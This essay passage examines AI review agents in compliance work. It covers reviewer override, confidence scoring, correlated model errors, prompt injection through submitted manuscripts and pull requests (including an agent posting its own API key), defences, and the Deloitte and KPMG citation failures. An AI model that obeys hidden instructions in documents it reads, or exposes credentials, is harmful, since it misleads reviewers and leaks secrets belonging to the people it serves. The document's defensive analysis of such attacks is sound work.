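Qwen became much more cautious. It kept all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the rule, but it brought 47 of the 48 rule-breaking proposals into line, compared with Qwen's 27. Neither model escalated any cases.

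The same change in wording made one reviewer too passive and left the other as destructive as before. The gate would have prevented Mistral from spoiling any of the correct proposals. A firm that relies on instructions to restrain a reviewer would have to retest them each time it changed the model.

A longer audit form did not reliably help either. Ali required the reviewer to copy one more figure, the recommended option's total distance from all the parties' wishes, which the second duty is to minimise. With broad override, the number of optimal choices in 288 reviews rose from 24 to 34 for Mistral but fell from 23 to 17 for Qwen. Mistral also brought only 85% of rule-breaking proposals into line with the rule, down from 100%. Much of this decline is probably because software could not read 38 of Mistral's 288 longer forms, and an unreadable form leaves the proposal in place.

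### How far the results apply

Ali used compressed versions of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, with Qwen's extended reasoning switched off. Stronger reviewers would probably spoil far fewer correct proposals. The tasks also have answers that a program can calculate, so nobody would need a language model for them in practice.

Stronger models can still reject good answers for bad reasons. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 leading models a choice of designs for a computer system, along with the recommendation of a simulator that contained a planted flaw. The flaw changed which design was best in half of the problems, and changed only the simulator's predictions in the other half. The published scores imply that GPT-6 Sol was right on about 95% of the problems where the recommendation was valid and 37% of those where it wasn't. Grok 4.7 had almost the same average,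 but its scores were about 77% and 57%.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both types, but even the strongest models sometimes abandoned a valid recommendation. Asking the models to review their choices helped the strongest ones restore some of those recommendations, but led several other models to make new errors. An agent reviewing a customer check could also reject a valid conclusion if it correctly noticed that a register entry was old but wrongly concluded that the owner had changed.

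An evidence gate suits rules that code can check from a short record. Suppose an agent clears Halden without looking up who owns Corran, and the reviewer wants to overturn the clearance. A reviewer with broad override could do so by saying that the ownership looks opaque. With a gate, the reviewer would have to cite the register entry that names Corran as a shareholder, and code would confirm that the trace contains no lookup of Corran's owner.

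Some justified doubts, such as a suspicion that a document is forged, can't meet such a standard. Ali suggests, but did not test, letting a reviewer act alone on provable violations and sending other changes to a person or a further vote. The standard also depends on what the underlying rule requires. If the rule doesn't require a lookup of corporate owners, the reviewer can't prove that skipping it was a violation.

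### Finding the doubtful calls

If people handle the cases that a reviewer can't settle, the firm needs a way to choose those cases. A threshold on the agent's own confidence, like Amazon's, misses errors that the agent is confident about. Asking the agent the same question several times may not help either, because some leading models nearly always repeat the same tool call.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, take the signal from a second model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the word fragment from which it builds text. Companies that sell access to leading models usually hide these numbers, but anyone can read them from an open model. The method gives a small open model the same context as the agent, together with the proposed tool call, and calculates scores such as these:

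- **Teacher forcing** measures how probable the open model finds the values in the call, such as a name or a date.
- **Request-PMI** measures how much more probable the customer's request makes those values. It is log P(values | full context) − log P(values | context without the request).
- **The verdict** is the probability that the open model gives to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct.

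Suppose an agent searches for "Tomas Reeve". If the open model gives that name a probability of 0.2 with the request and 0.001 without it, the request-PMI is ln(0.2/0.001), or about 5.3. A default value such as "US" might have a probability of 0.6 with or without the request, so its request-PMI would be zero, meaning that the request doesn't support it. Teacher forcing alone would score "US" higher than the name, at 0.6 against 0.2.

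Zhao and colleagues at Amazon judge each score by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct call above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. They don't name the agents' models. On hard coding problems, a larger open model's verdict reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. Across five other data sets, a smaller model's verdict was only 0.022 better than the agent's confidence. When the user left out a required detail, the verdict was close to guessing, at 0.517. Combining scores was the safest choice when the researchers did not know what type of error to expect.

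A firm can use the ranking to accept the half of the calls with the highest scores and send the rest to people. On one set of tool calls, 37% of all calls were correct, compared with 52% of the accepted half. On another, the figures were 69% and 74%. The method concentrates errors in the escalated half, but at least a quarter of the accepted calls in each set were still wrong. The ranking is therefore better suited to setting the order in which a compliance department reviews calls than to exempting some of them from review.

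The score can also go back to the agent. Zhao and colleagues attached it to each tool result and let the agent decide what to do next. They compared this with attaching a random number, which might make an agent more careful even though it carries no information.

| What the agent received after each step | Success on NL2BASH | Success on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result only | 39.9% | 59.5% |
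| Tool result and a random number | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Tool result and the confidence score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

The real score helped more than a random number on NL2BASH, where agents write operating system commands, but the two worked equally well on AppWorld, where agents write programs that operate everyday apps. The researchers attribute the difference to how errors appear. Faulty programs in AppWorld mostly stop with an error message, which already shows the agent what went wrong. In a set of published NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps returned a normal-looking result, so an outside warning gave the agent new information.

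Compliance agents often face silent errors of this kind, but the method covers only some of them. It scores whether a call fits the request, so it could flag a search for a misspelled name. Like the RetryRealistic monitor, it cannot detect when a correct query returns only half of a customer's payments. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it works when the deciding fact is missing from the context.

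### How often models make the same mistake

A reviewer can't correct an error that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues also found high agreement on wrong answers in a second, larger collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often.

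Shared errors also distort estimates of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models because the grader marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A firm that uses a model to estimate its agent's error rate may therefore get too low a figure, so it should first compare the model's grades with established answers.

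The overlap can be larger in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical of human forecasters.

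These figures measure different things, and none directly measures the share of an agent's errors that a reviewer will miss. That share also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong when the agent is. In the earlier example, the agent made 20 wrong proposals. Suppose the reviewer works out its own answer to each case and gets ten of those 20 right. If it gives the same wrong answer as the agent in six of the other ten, it will approve those six. In the remaining four, it will notice a disagreement but propose a different wrong answer. It also disagrees with eight of the 80 correct proposals.

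If the reviewer's answer is always accepted, 82 proposals end up correct. If a person who decides correctly settles every disagreement instead, she sees 22 cases and 94 proposals end up correct. The six shared errors remain because the agents agree on those cases, so she never sees them.

The result is worse when a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as clearing or flagging a name. If the agent and the reviewer are both wrong, they have given the same answer, so the reviewer would approve all ten of the errors it shares with the agent, and 90 proposals would end up correct. To find these errors, the firm would have to sample the cases on which the models agree, as with the sanctions cases that agents clear.

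## Submitted documents that give the reviewer instructions

The party under review can deliberately cause the agent to make an error, because it writes much of what the agent reads, and it gains from a favourable conclusion. A company fills in its bank account application, a scientist writes the paper under review, and a programmer writes the code change that a review agent assesses. Any of them can add a sentence addressed to the agent, and if the agent treats it as an instruction, this is called prompt injection.

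Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because the firm's instructions, the submitted document and the results of tool calls all reach the model as one text. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat a sentence in the document as evidence and not as an instruction. An error caused by a tool failure may help or hurt the applicant, but an applicant who plants an instruction can aim for an error that helps.

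Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned in 2025 that invisible instructions in a court filing could "skew a compliance check", according to Techdirt. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes such a filing from 2026, whose author was sanctioned. It also cites a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of 196,682 résumés.

### The manuscripts found in 2025

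Some peer reviewers of scientific papers give the manuscripts to a language model, with or without permission. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained hidden instructions for AI tools to give a good review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Human readers would not notice the instructions, but software that extracted the text from the file would pick them up.

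In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) repeated the search a few days later and found 18 such papers, all on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, including the minor weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

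Lin calls the count a lower bound, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before publication. A later case fits this pattern. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found a hidden instruction in a preprint. The journal version no longer contained it. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after its authors confirmed inserting the text.

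Reactions to the 2025 discovery were divided. The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* quotes a spokesperson for the South Korean university KAIST, who called the practice "absolutely unacceptable" and promised guidelines on AI use. A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers said they would withdraw it. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice. According to Lin, the defence was that hidden text exposes reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this because the instructions all benefited the author, and an honest trap would use one that didn't.

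### Conference rules and the organisers' own hidden text

By 2026, leading machine-learning conferences had explicit rules against prompt injection. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at it in submitted papers. The organisers may reject all of an author's submissions for a single violation, even if some co-authors did not know about it. ICLR classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

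ICML's organisers also used hidden text to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper to include both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a reviewer is very unlikely to use both by coincidence. The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people this way, and a person checked each review. They then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught.

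In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. That instruction was harmless, so models may be less likely to follow one that asks for an undeserved acceptance. But the tests show that hidden text in a submitted file still reached leading models in early 2026 and usually changed what they wrote.

NeurIPS, a third conference, set a similar trap in 2026, and it confused some honest reviewers. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted hidden text in it. He withdrew the objection when he found such text in a second paper. A bank that finds an instruction in a customer's document would likewise have to establish who put it there before treating it as evidence of fraud.

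### How often hidden text reversed a recommendation

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts, half preprints and half published. Each model first recommended accepting or rejecting the manuscript. The researchers then hid an instruction asking for the opposite and ran the review again. In a third round, they left the hidden text in place and told the model to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

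| Model | Accepted at first | Reversed by hidden text | Reversed despite the warning | Reported the hidden text after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82% | 57% | 39% | 99% |

Hidden text reversed 608 of the 720 recommendations (84%), and the warning lowered this only to 553 (77%). But the models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so most of the hidden instructions were to reject the paper, which an author would not want. Only 77 of the tests were attempts to turn a rejection into an acceptance. In those, the hidden text reversed 58 recommendations (75%) without the warning and 31 (40%) with it. The warning therefore seems to have helped more against the kind of manipulation that authors would attempt.

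Even the 58 may include some reversals that the hidden text did not cause. The researchers did not have the models review the unchanged manuscripts a second time, and models that accept 89% of papers might accept some on a second reading that they rejected on the first. Chance can't explain most of the reversals towards rejection, because the models rarely rejected a paper without being instructed to.

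DeepSeek reported the hidden text in 61% of the manuscripts but still reversed its recommendation in almost all of them, so a model may follow an instruction even when it detects it. A program could instead stop the review and send the manuscript to a person whenever the model reports hidden text. Under that rule, about two of the 180 manuscripts would have gone through with Claude, about 98 with Gemini and all 180 with GPT-4. Every manuscript in that round contained hidden text, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms the rule would cause.

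Some newer models are much better at resisting hidden instructions. Li and colleagues hid one instruction in each of 898 papers from three conferences and tested 12 models. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the hidden text raised GPT-5.4's score for 7 to 13%, depending on the conference, and Gemini 3 Flash's for 73 to 74%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model tested, was no more resistant than Gemini 3 Flash, so a firm can't assume that a newer model is safer.

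Other experiments found smaller effects. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports an average increase of about 0.35 points across 1,441 papers. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested GPT-4o with an instruction like those found on arXiv and could not show that the instruction worked, because the model already praised the papers without it. When a model already rates papers highly, an instruction can't raise the ratings much, so a small measured effect doesn't mean that the model ignored the instruction.

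Hidden text can also change which problems a model finds. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in versions of a urology paper and had three small, older models review them. When the paper contained hidden text, the share of reviews that found all the planted flaws in the methods section fell from 56% to 26%. An editor who ignored the model's rating and read only its list of problems would still have been misled. This also limits the protection at the AAAI conference, where, according to Lin, AI reviews have no scores and accompany human reviews.

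### A code reviewer that can read secrets

A reviewer of scientific papers produces only text, but agents that review software often have tools as well. Microsoft (2026) examined the GitHub version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Programmers use GitHub to store code and discuss changes, which they propose in pull requests. According to Microsoft, the agent reads a pull request's changed lines, title, description and comments, then posts its findings. In some projects it can also edit files and submit its own changes.

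The agent runs on a machine that holds credentials, including the key the project uses to pay for Anthropic's models. Claude Code could remove these credentials from the environment where the agent ran commands, but Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could access the key. Anthropic fixed this after Microsoft reported it.

When a reviewing agent has tools and credentials, an instruction in a pull request can cause damage during the review. If the agent reads a key and includes it in a public comment, rejecting the pull request afterwards doesn't make the key secret again. The agent doesn't need a tool for contacting outside servers to do this, because posting comments is part of its job. Without tools or credentials, the worst result would be a wrong approval, which a person could still overrule before the change took effect.

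OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan, a security researcher working with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, put an instruction in a pull request, and Anthropic's security-review agent posted its own key as a comment. The same instruction worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

Attackers may not need special access to a project. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that GitHub agents commonly hold an access token for the site, and that anyone with an account can start many of these agents, for example by filing a bug report.

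The software around the model can contribute to a successful attack as much as the model does. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on five automated workflows from four AI providers. In the most serious weaknesses, the software loaded settings from a proposed change before anyone had accepted it and gave them the authority of the project's operator. Even a model that ignored every suspicious sentence in the code under review could then follow those settings. The remedy is to load settings only from the accepted version of the project.

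A bank's review agent would pose a similar risk if it could open other customers' files and send email. An instruction in one applicant's documents might then lead the agent to expose another customer's data, even if it reached the right conclusion about the applicant.

### Giving the agent only what a person would see

Lin suggests detecting hidden text by turning each page into an image, using software to recognise the visible words, and comparing them with the text extracted directly from the file. A large difference suggests that the file contains words a reader can't see. Recognition errors and image descriptions for blind readers also cause differences, so a person has to check the flagged files. Lin did not test the method, but Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a model's response to their hidden instructions depended partly on how it read the file.

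Comparing the two versions does not detect manipulation in visible text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The changes looked like ordinary editing and cost about a dollar per paper. In a customer check, an applicant could similarly describe a risky business in words that a model tends to rate as safe.

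### Separating reading from acting

A firm can limit the damage by dividing the work between a component that reads the submitted document and one that can act. For Halden Marine Supplies, the invented applicant, this could work as follows:

1. A reading model receives the application and a blank form. It has no tools and no access to other files.
2. It fills in the form with the company number, the owners' names and the type of business.
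3. Code rejects the form unless each entry has the right format, such as a number of fixed length or a choice from a list.
4. A second component, which never sees the application, uses the form to search the company register and the sanctions list.

An instruction in the application can now influence only the form. It can't make the reading model send an email, because that model has no way to send one. But it can still make the model enter a false owner. The same weakness remains when an agent plans its steps before reading outside text. A free-text field, such as a summary of the business, could also carry the instruction to the second component, so the form should have as few of these fields as possible, and the second component should not use them to choose its actions.

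Minimal permissions protect against instructions that get past the other defences. The second component needs to read the register and the sanctions list, but not to open other customers' files or change the bank's records. Microsoft advises treating any workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and has access to secrets, file-reading tools or outside communication. Permissions have to cover every route to a secret, since in Claude Code one tool had a protection that another lacked. Minimal permissions don't correct a wrong verdict.

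### Checking claims and favourable results

The firm can protect the verdict by checking the applicant's claims against sources the applicant doesn't control. If the application names Petra Oram as Halden's only owner but the register also lists Corran Holdings, code can compare the two and stop the case. Hidden text in the application doesn't affect that comparison. However, registers can contain information that companies supplied about themselves, so a match is weaker evidence than it appears.

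Not every claim has such a source. A program can run the tests for a code change, but the tests must come from the project, not from the person who submitted the change. No database records whether a scientific paper is sound, so an editor has to rely on experts who read it themselves.

A firm can also have people review unusually favourable results, but this works only if favourable results are rare. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without hidden text. Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers contain hidden text that always works. If the model accepts 95% of the other 990, an editor would have to check about 950 acceptances to find those 10. If it accepts only 20%, she would have to check about 208.

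Customer checks are closer to the lenient case, because most applicants are honest and most checks should end in approval. People could instead look for cases where the agent's conclusion is more favorable than independent records support, such as a low risk rating for a company with opaque ownership. An applicant who knows which records the firm uses might still avoid a mismatch, so the firm also needs to check a random sample of approved cases.

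## The Deloitte report and other unchecked professional work

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a compliance review that cited books that don't exist and attributed invented words to a judge. These errors were unintentional, unlike hidden instructions meant to mislead a reviewer. Deloitte's staff had used AI tools while preparing the text, and their own review before delivery missed the errors.

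### What the government commissioned

The review concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software Australia uses to penalise people on welfare who don't meet their obligations, for example by pausing their payments. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte examined the system from December 2024 to June 2025. Deloitte also looked closely at the software's code. It delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June and the final report on 4 July, for about A$440,000 (US$290,000).

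Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the corrected version of the final report, concludes that the consultants cannot assure the department that the system works as the law requires. The department had given them documents with more than 370 business rules, many with no clear link to a law or policy, so officials could not reliably trace a penalty to the provision that allowed it. Three defects had harmed at least 1,326 people, and two of them had gone unnoticed for over five years.

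### The false sources and who noticed them

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that many of the footnotes in Deloitte's report were impossible to trace and alerted the media, as Fortune (2025) reports. On 22 August, a journalist emailed a list of suspect references to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published the emails under freedom-of-information law in *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025).

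Six footnotes in the final report, each with page numbers, cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* as a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that she had never written it. A second book attributed to her and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not exist either. The report also cited a real article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title.

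Five days later, the journalist asked about a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, in which a welfare recipient had challenged an automated debt. Deloitte had attributed two sentences on the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders. The orders contain neither those sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte had also misspelled the judge's name and given the case number of an unrelated migration case.

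Department staff checked the footnotes one by one. Their table has about 140 entries for the final report, and they marked roughly a third as needing review. Many of these had small faults, such as a wrong year. But for about one entry in six, staff could not find the source or noted that it did not exist. A source that staff couldn't find wasn't necessarily invented, since a government fact sheet, for example, may have gone offline.

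The department had checked some of the references before it accepted the report. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the draft, including three links that led to missing pages and several broken by stray spaces. But the footnotes citing Crawford's supposed books had no links, so checking links could not have exposed them.

### Which AI tools Deloitte used

Deloitte first publicly explained its use of AI in the corrected report, which the department published in early October. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) quotes a new passage in the methodology that discloses a "tool chain" based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rudge called this a confession that an AI had done the core analysis, and said nobody could trust the recommendations any longer.

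Deloitte had already given a more detailed account in a letter of 2 September, which is in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The tool chain helped to analyse the software's code, and the client had agreed to its use in advance. Separately, just before delivery, the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten an existing summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format" the citations from a source list and a style guide. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had caused the citation errors. Its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

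The AI disclosure in the corrected report therefore concerns a different tool from the ones Deloitte connects with the false citations. Deloitte's letter about the corrections, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), lists the tool chain as the only addition about AI. The same documents show that the employment department learned of the editing tasks from Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance. Deloitte claimed in that letter to have told the employment department that AI caused the errors, but the employment department objected that Deloitte had never done so.

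The AI that produced the false citations is known only to have helped with drafting. Deloitte says staff gave a model text and a prompt, and the model returned more text. It doesn't mention a review agent that gathered evidence through tool calls. Two web addresses in the original footnotes end with a site's name, a plus sign, a number and the site's name again, which resembles the source labels ChatGPT adds after a web search. This hints at a search tool, but doesn't show that the model used one for the false citations. Deloitte also doesn't say whether the model in the code-analysis tool chain chose its own tool calls.

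Asking a model to "complete" a citation is risky if it can't search a library catalogue, because it can only guess a missing volume or page number. An agent with the right tools could have looked the number up, and its trace would have shown whether it did. Deloitte doesn't explain how the invented quotation entered the *Amato* summary. The model may have added it while shortening the text, or it may already have been in the summary that staff gave the model.

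### The refund and Deloitte's defence

On 8 September, the department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price. Deloitte had acknowledged that its team broke the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI. A department spokesman later told Tadros and Karp that Deloitte had agreed to repay the instalment, but wouldn't name the sum. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

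Deloitte did not change its findings or recommendations, and the department accepted that their substance stood. But Deloitte had wrongly assured the department, on the day of the journalist's first query, that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. The false quotation in the body of the report was found five days later. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", without describing the corrections on its web page.

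Deloitte has faced a similar allegation in Canada, where Fortune (2025) reports that a costly study for a government contained fabricated research.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG, another large consultancy, published the report *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. According to the Indian Express, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources. The others were misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to check. GPTZero also judged nearly half of the report's claims to be false, unsupported or attributed to the wrong source.

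GPTZero has a commercial interest in such discoveries, but other organisations also disputed parts of the report. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said that KPMG's descriptions of their use of AI were untrue or misleading. The report also credited the airline Emirates with a mobile chatbot named Sara that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a physical robot that can't change bookings.

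KPMG said that it was reviewing the circumstances and that it expects staff to check content and sources. It did not confirm that anyone had used AI to write the report. Bad citations are weak evidence of AI use because people also misremember titles and copy references they haven't read. Deloitte admitted that AI caused its citation errors, but AI use at KPMG is still only an inference from the kind of mistakes in the report.

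### Four questions for each source

A reviewer doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote a citation to check it. Four questions would have exposed the errors at both firms:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Does the quotation match?
4. Does the conclusion survive if the source is removed?

To answer the first question, the reviewer looks for the source in a library catalogue, a court database or the publisher's own list. Asking the model that wrote the citation is not an independent check. The author, title and number all have to belong to the same work. The case number Deloitte gave for *Amato* exists, so a program that searched only for the number would have found a case and passed the citation.

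Even a small sample would probably have revealed the problem. If one entry in six has no findable source, the chance that 20 randomly chosen entries all pass is (5/6)^20, or about 3%. At KPMG, a reviewer who picked two of the 45 citations at random would have had a 1% chance of finding both correct (5/45 × 4/44). When a sample turns up errors, someone still has to check the remaining citations to find out which are wrong.

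People make mistakes in this work too. The Statement of Assurance lists an article by Carney under the *Monash University Law Review*, but the final report lists it under the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. The department's staff marked both entries "Accurate". They also flagged an incorrect number for an Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but passed it in two others. A program that grouped entries with the same title would have found both inconsistencies.

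To answer the second question, someone has to read the source. Deloitte cited Carney's article to support a recommendation to build the welfare software from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against excessive restrictions on welfare recipients. Deloitte replied that modular software could allow more human judgement in complex cases and that the conflict was "largely academic". That may be a good case for modules, but it only shows that the recommendation is compatible with Carney's view. Deloitte did not cite a passage where Carney recommends modular software.

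Asking this question at KPMG would have exposed the case studies whose sources did not support them. It would not have exposed claims with no source, so a reviewer also has to list the factual statements that lack a footnote. The simplest way to check a description of another organisation's work is to ask that organisation before publication. A reviewer should also compare the figures with the firm's other publications. In KPMG's report, just over 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, compared with 71% in another KPMG survey published the same month. The two surveys may have covered different people, but readers need an explanation of the difference.

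The third question is the easiest to automate. A program can search the text of the judge's orders for the quoted words and block the document if it doesn't find them. It should search the whole text, not just the cited paragraph, because a real quotation can have the wrong paragraph number. Another of Deloitte's quotations from *Amato* was real but came from paragraph 9, while the footnote cited paragraph 30. The program also needs to allow for some differences in punctuation and some scanning errors, and a person has to check that the surrounding text doesn't change the quotation's meaning.

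The reviewer uses the fourth question to judge how much a false source matters, by deleting the source and everything taken from it and then considering what still supports the conclusion. Deloitte's main finding passes this test fairly well because it rests on the department's documents, interviews with its staff and an examination of the code, none of which relies on Crawford's supposed books. Rudge's broader objection would apply if the tool chain had misread the code, but none of the errors found so far came from there. Outsiders can't settle the matter because many of the interviews and documents are not public.

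Some of the recommendations are harder to assess. The advice to develop an overall strategy for the software may be sound engineering, but the journalist disputed whether the article cited for it supports it. Without that article, the advice would need another argument. If the false *Amato* quotation had been the only support for a statement about the law, Deloitte would have had to remove that statement too.

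The reviewer should ask the fourth question before anyone looks for a replacement source, because if a writer has to search for a source after finishing a sentence, the sentence may never have had evidence behind it. In its first reply, Deloitte proposed replacing all six references to Crawford's nonexistent book with one real chapter she co-wrote. The original footnotes cited six different page ranges, but the replacement gave no page numbers. Tadros and Karp report that the corrected version deleted the references to Crawford's supposed books.

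An agent with access to catalogues and court databases could do much of the work on the first three questions. It should return the passage it relied on for each claim and say clearly when it can't find one. A person would still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim, preferably before seeing the agent's opinion, to reduce the risk of automation bias.

### Separating the preparer from the assessor

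A single team or model can answer all four questions and still approve its own mistakes. Auditors therefore separate the preparer, who collects the evidence and describes what a company does, from the assessor, who tests that description and writes the conclusion. The assessor must be able to choose her own tests and refuse to sign.

In 2026, a whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of producing fraudulent audit reports and fabricating evidence for hundreds of customers, according to a summary by Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary. Delve's customers wanted SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Buyers often ask for such a report before they trust a supplier with their data. The whistleblower also says that audit conclusions existed before any independent review, and that Delve used little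 AI. Delve denies wrongdoing and says that independent auditors issue the reports. Mondaq describes the matter as still unfolding.

Both sides could be partly right about who did what. An outside auditor may sign every report and still add nothing if the software company has already written the conclusion. Suppose a company has to remove former employees' access to its systems within a day of their departure. The preparer collects the list of departures and the access records. An independent assessor picks 25 departures herself, checks each one in the original system and finds two people who still have access. She then has to overturn the conclusion "no exceptions found" if it was already in the draft. Had she signed without opening the system, her signature would have shown only that she received the draft.

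Customers can see some signs that an assessment is missing. Mondaq advises them to ask who performed the audit, whether that firm had a conflict of interest and when the testing took place, and to be curious if dozens of companies all report zero incidents. A customer could also ask for the dates of the conclusion's first draft and the last test. Auditors use templates, so a draft that predates the tests doesn't prove fraud, but its findings should have been blank.

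If the accuser is right about the lack of AI, better models would not have prevented the alleged problem. Even without a language model, software can fill in the same favourable conclusion for every customer. A firm that uses a review agent can create the same problem if one agent collects the evidence, writes the conclusion and completes the auditor's test sheet. Giving the test sheet to a second agent helps only if that agent retrieves some of the evidence itself.

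The people who checked Deloitte's report had different degrees of independence from it. Before delivery, the firm reviewed its own work. After the errors became public, Deloitte ordered what it called an independent review under its chief risk officer. That review was separate from the project team, but the firm's own money and reputation were still at stake. The department had an interest in an accurate report, but also in not having published a bad one. Rudge, who had not worked on the report for either side, found the errors by checking the sources.

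### A survey of skipped checks and fines

Hodge (2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that, in a November 2026 survey, teams that skip checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as those that don't. This ratio can't be interpreted without the sample size and the fine rates. For example, if 6 of 50 teams that skipped checks reported a fine (12%), compared with 6 of 150 that checked (4%), the ratio would be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 9.

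Even a large sample would not show that skipping checks caused the fines. Departments with too few staff may skip checks on AI output and also file reports late, which can lead to fines on its own. Suppose 13% of understaffed departments and 3% of well-staffed ones receive a fine, whether or not they check AI output. If 90% of the teams that skip checks are understaffed, but only 10% of the teams that check are, the fine rates are:

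- teams that skip checks: 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 3% = 12%
- teams that check: 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4%

The ratio is again 3, although in this example checking has no effect at all.

A team may also have received its fine before it began using AI, or for something that didn't involve AI. A fine may lead a firm to introduce checks, which would make checking look less useful than it is. To show causation, researchers would need the date and reason for each fine, and ideally a comparison of similar firms before and after some of them introduced checks.

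The share of firms that check AI output also depends on what counts as a check. Another survey, ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), covered 261 members of a compliance association and clients of ACA, a compliance adviser. It found that 60% of firms had continuous human review of AI output and another 26% reviewed it occasionally, but only 38% had a formal programme for testing it. Only 51% of respondents were confident they could quickly produce documents showing their oversight.

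Deloitte's project team could truthfully have reported in either survey that it reviewed AI output. A survey would be more useful if it recorded how many cited sources the reviewer opened, how many errors she found, and whether she helped write the document.

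## Reconstructing and auditing what an agent did

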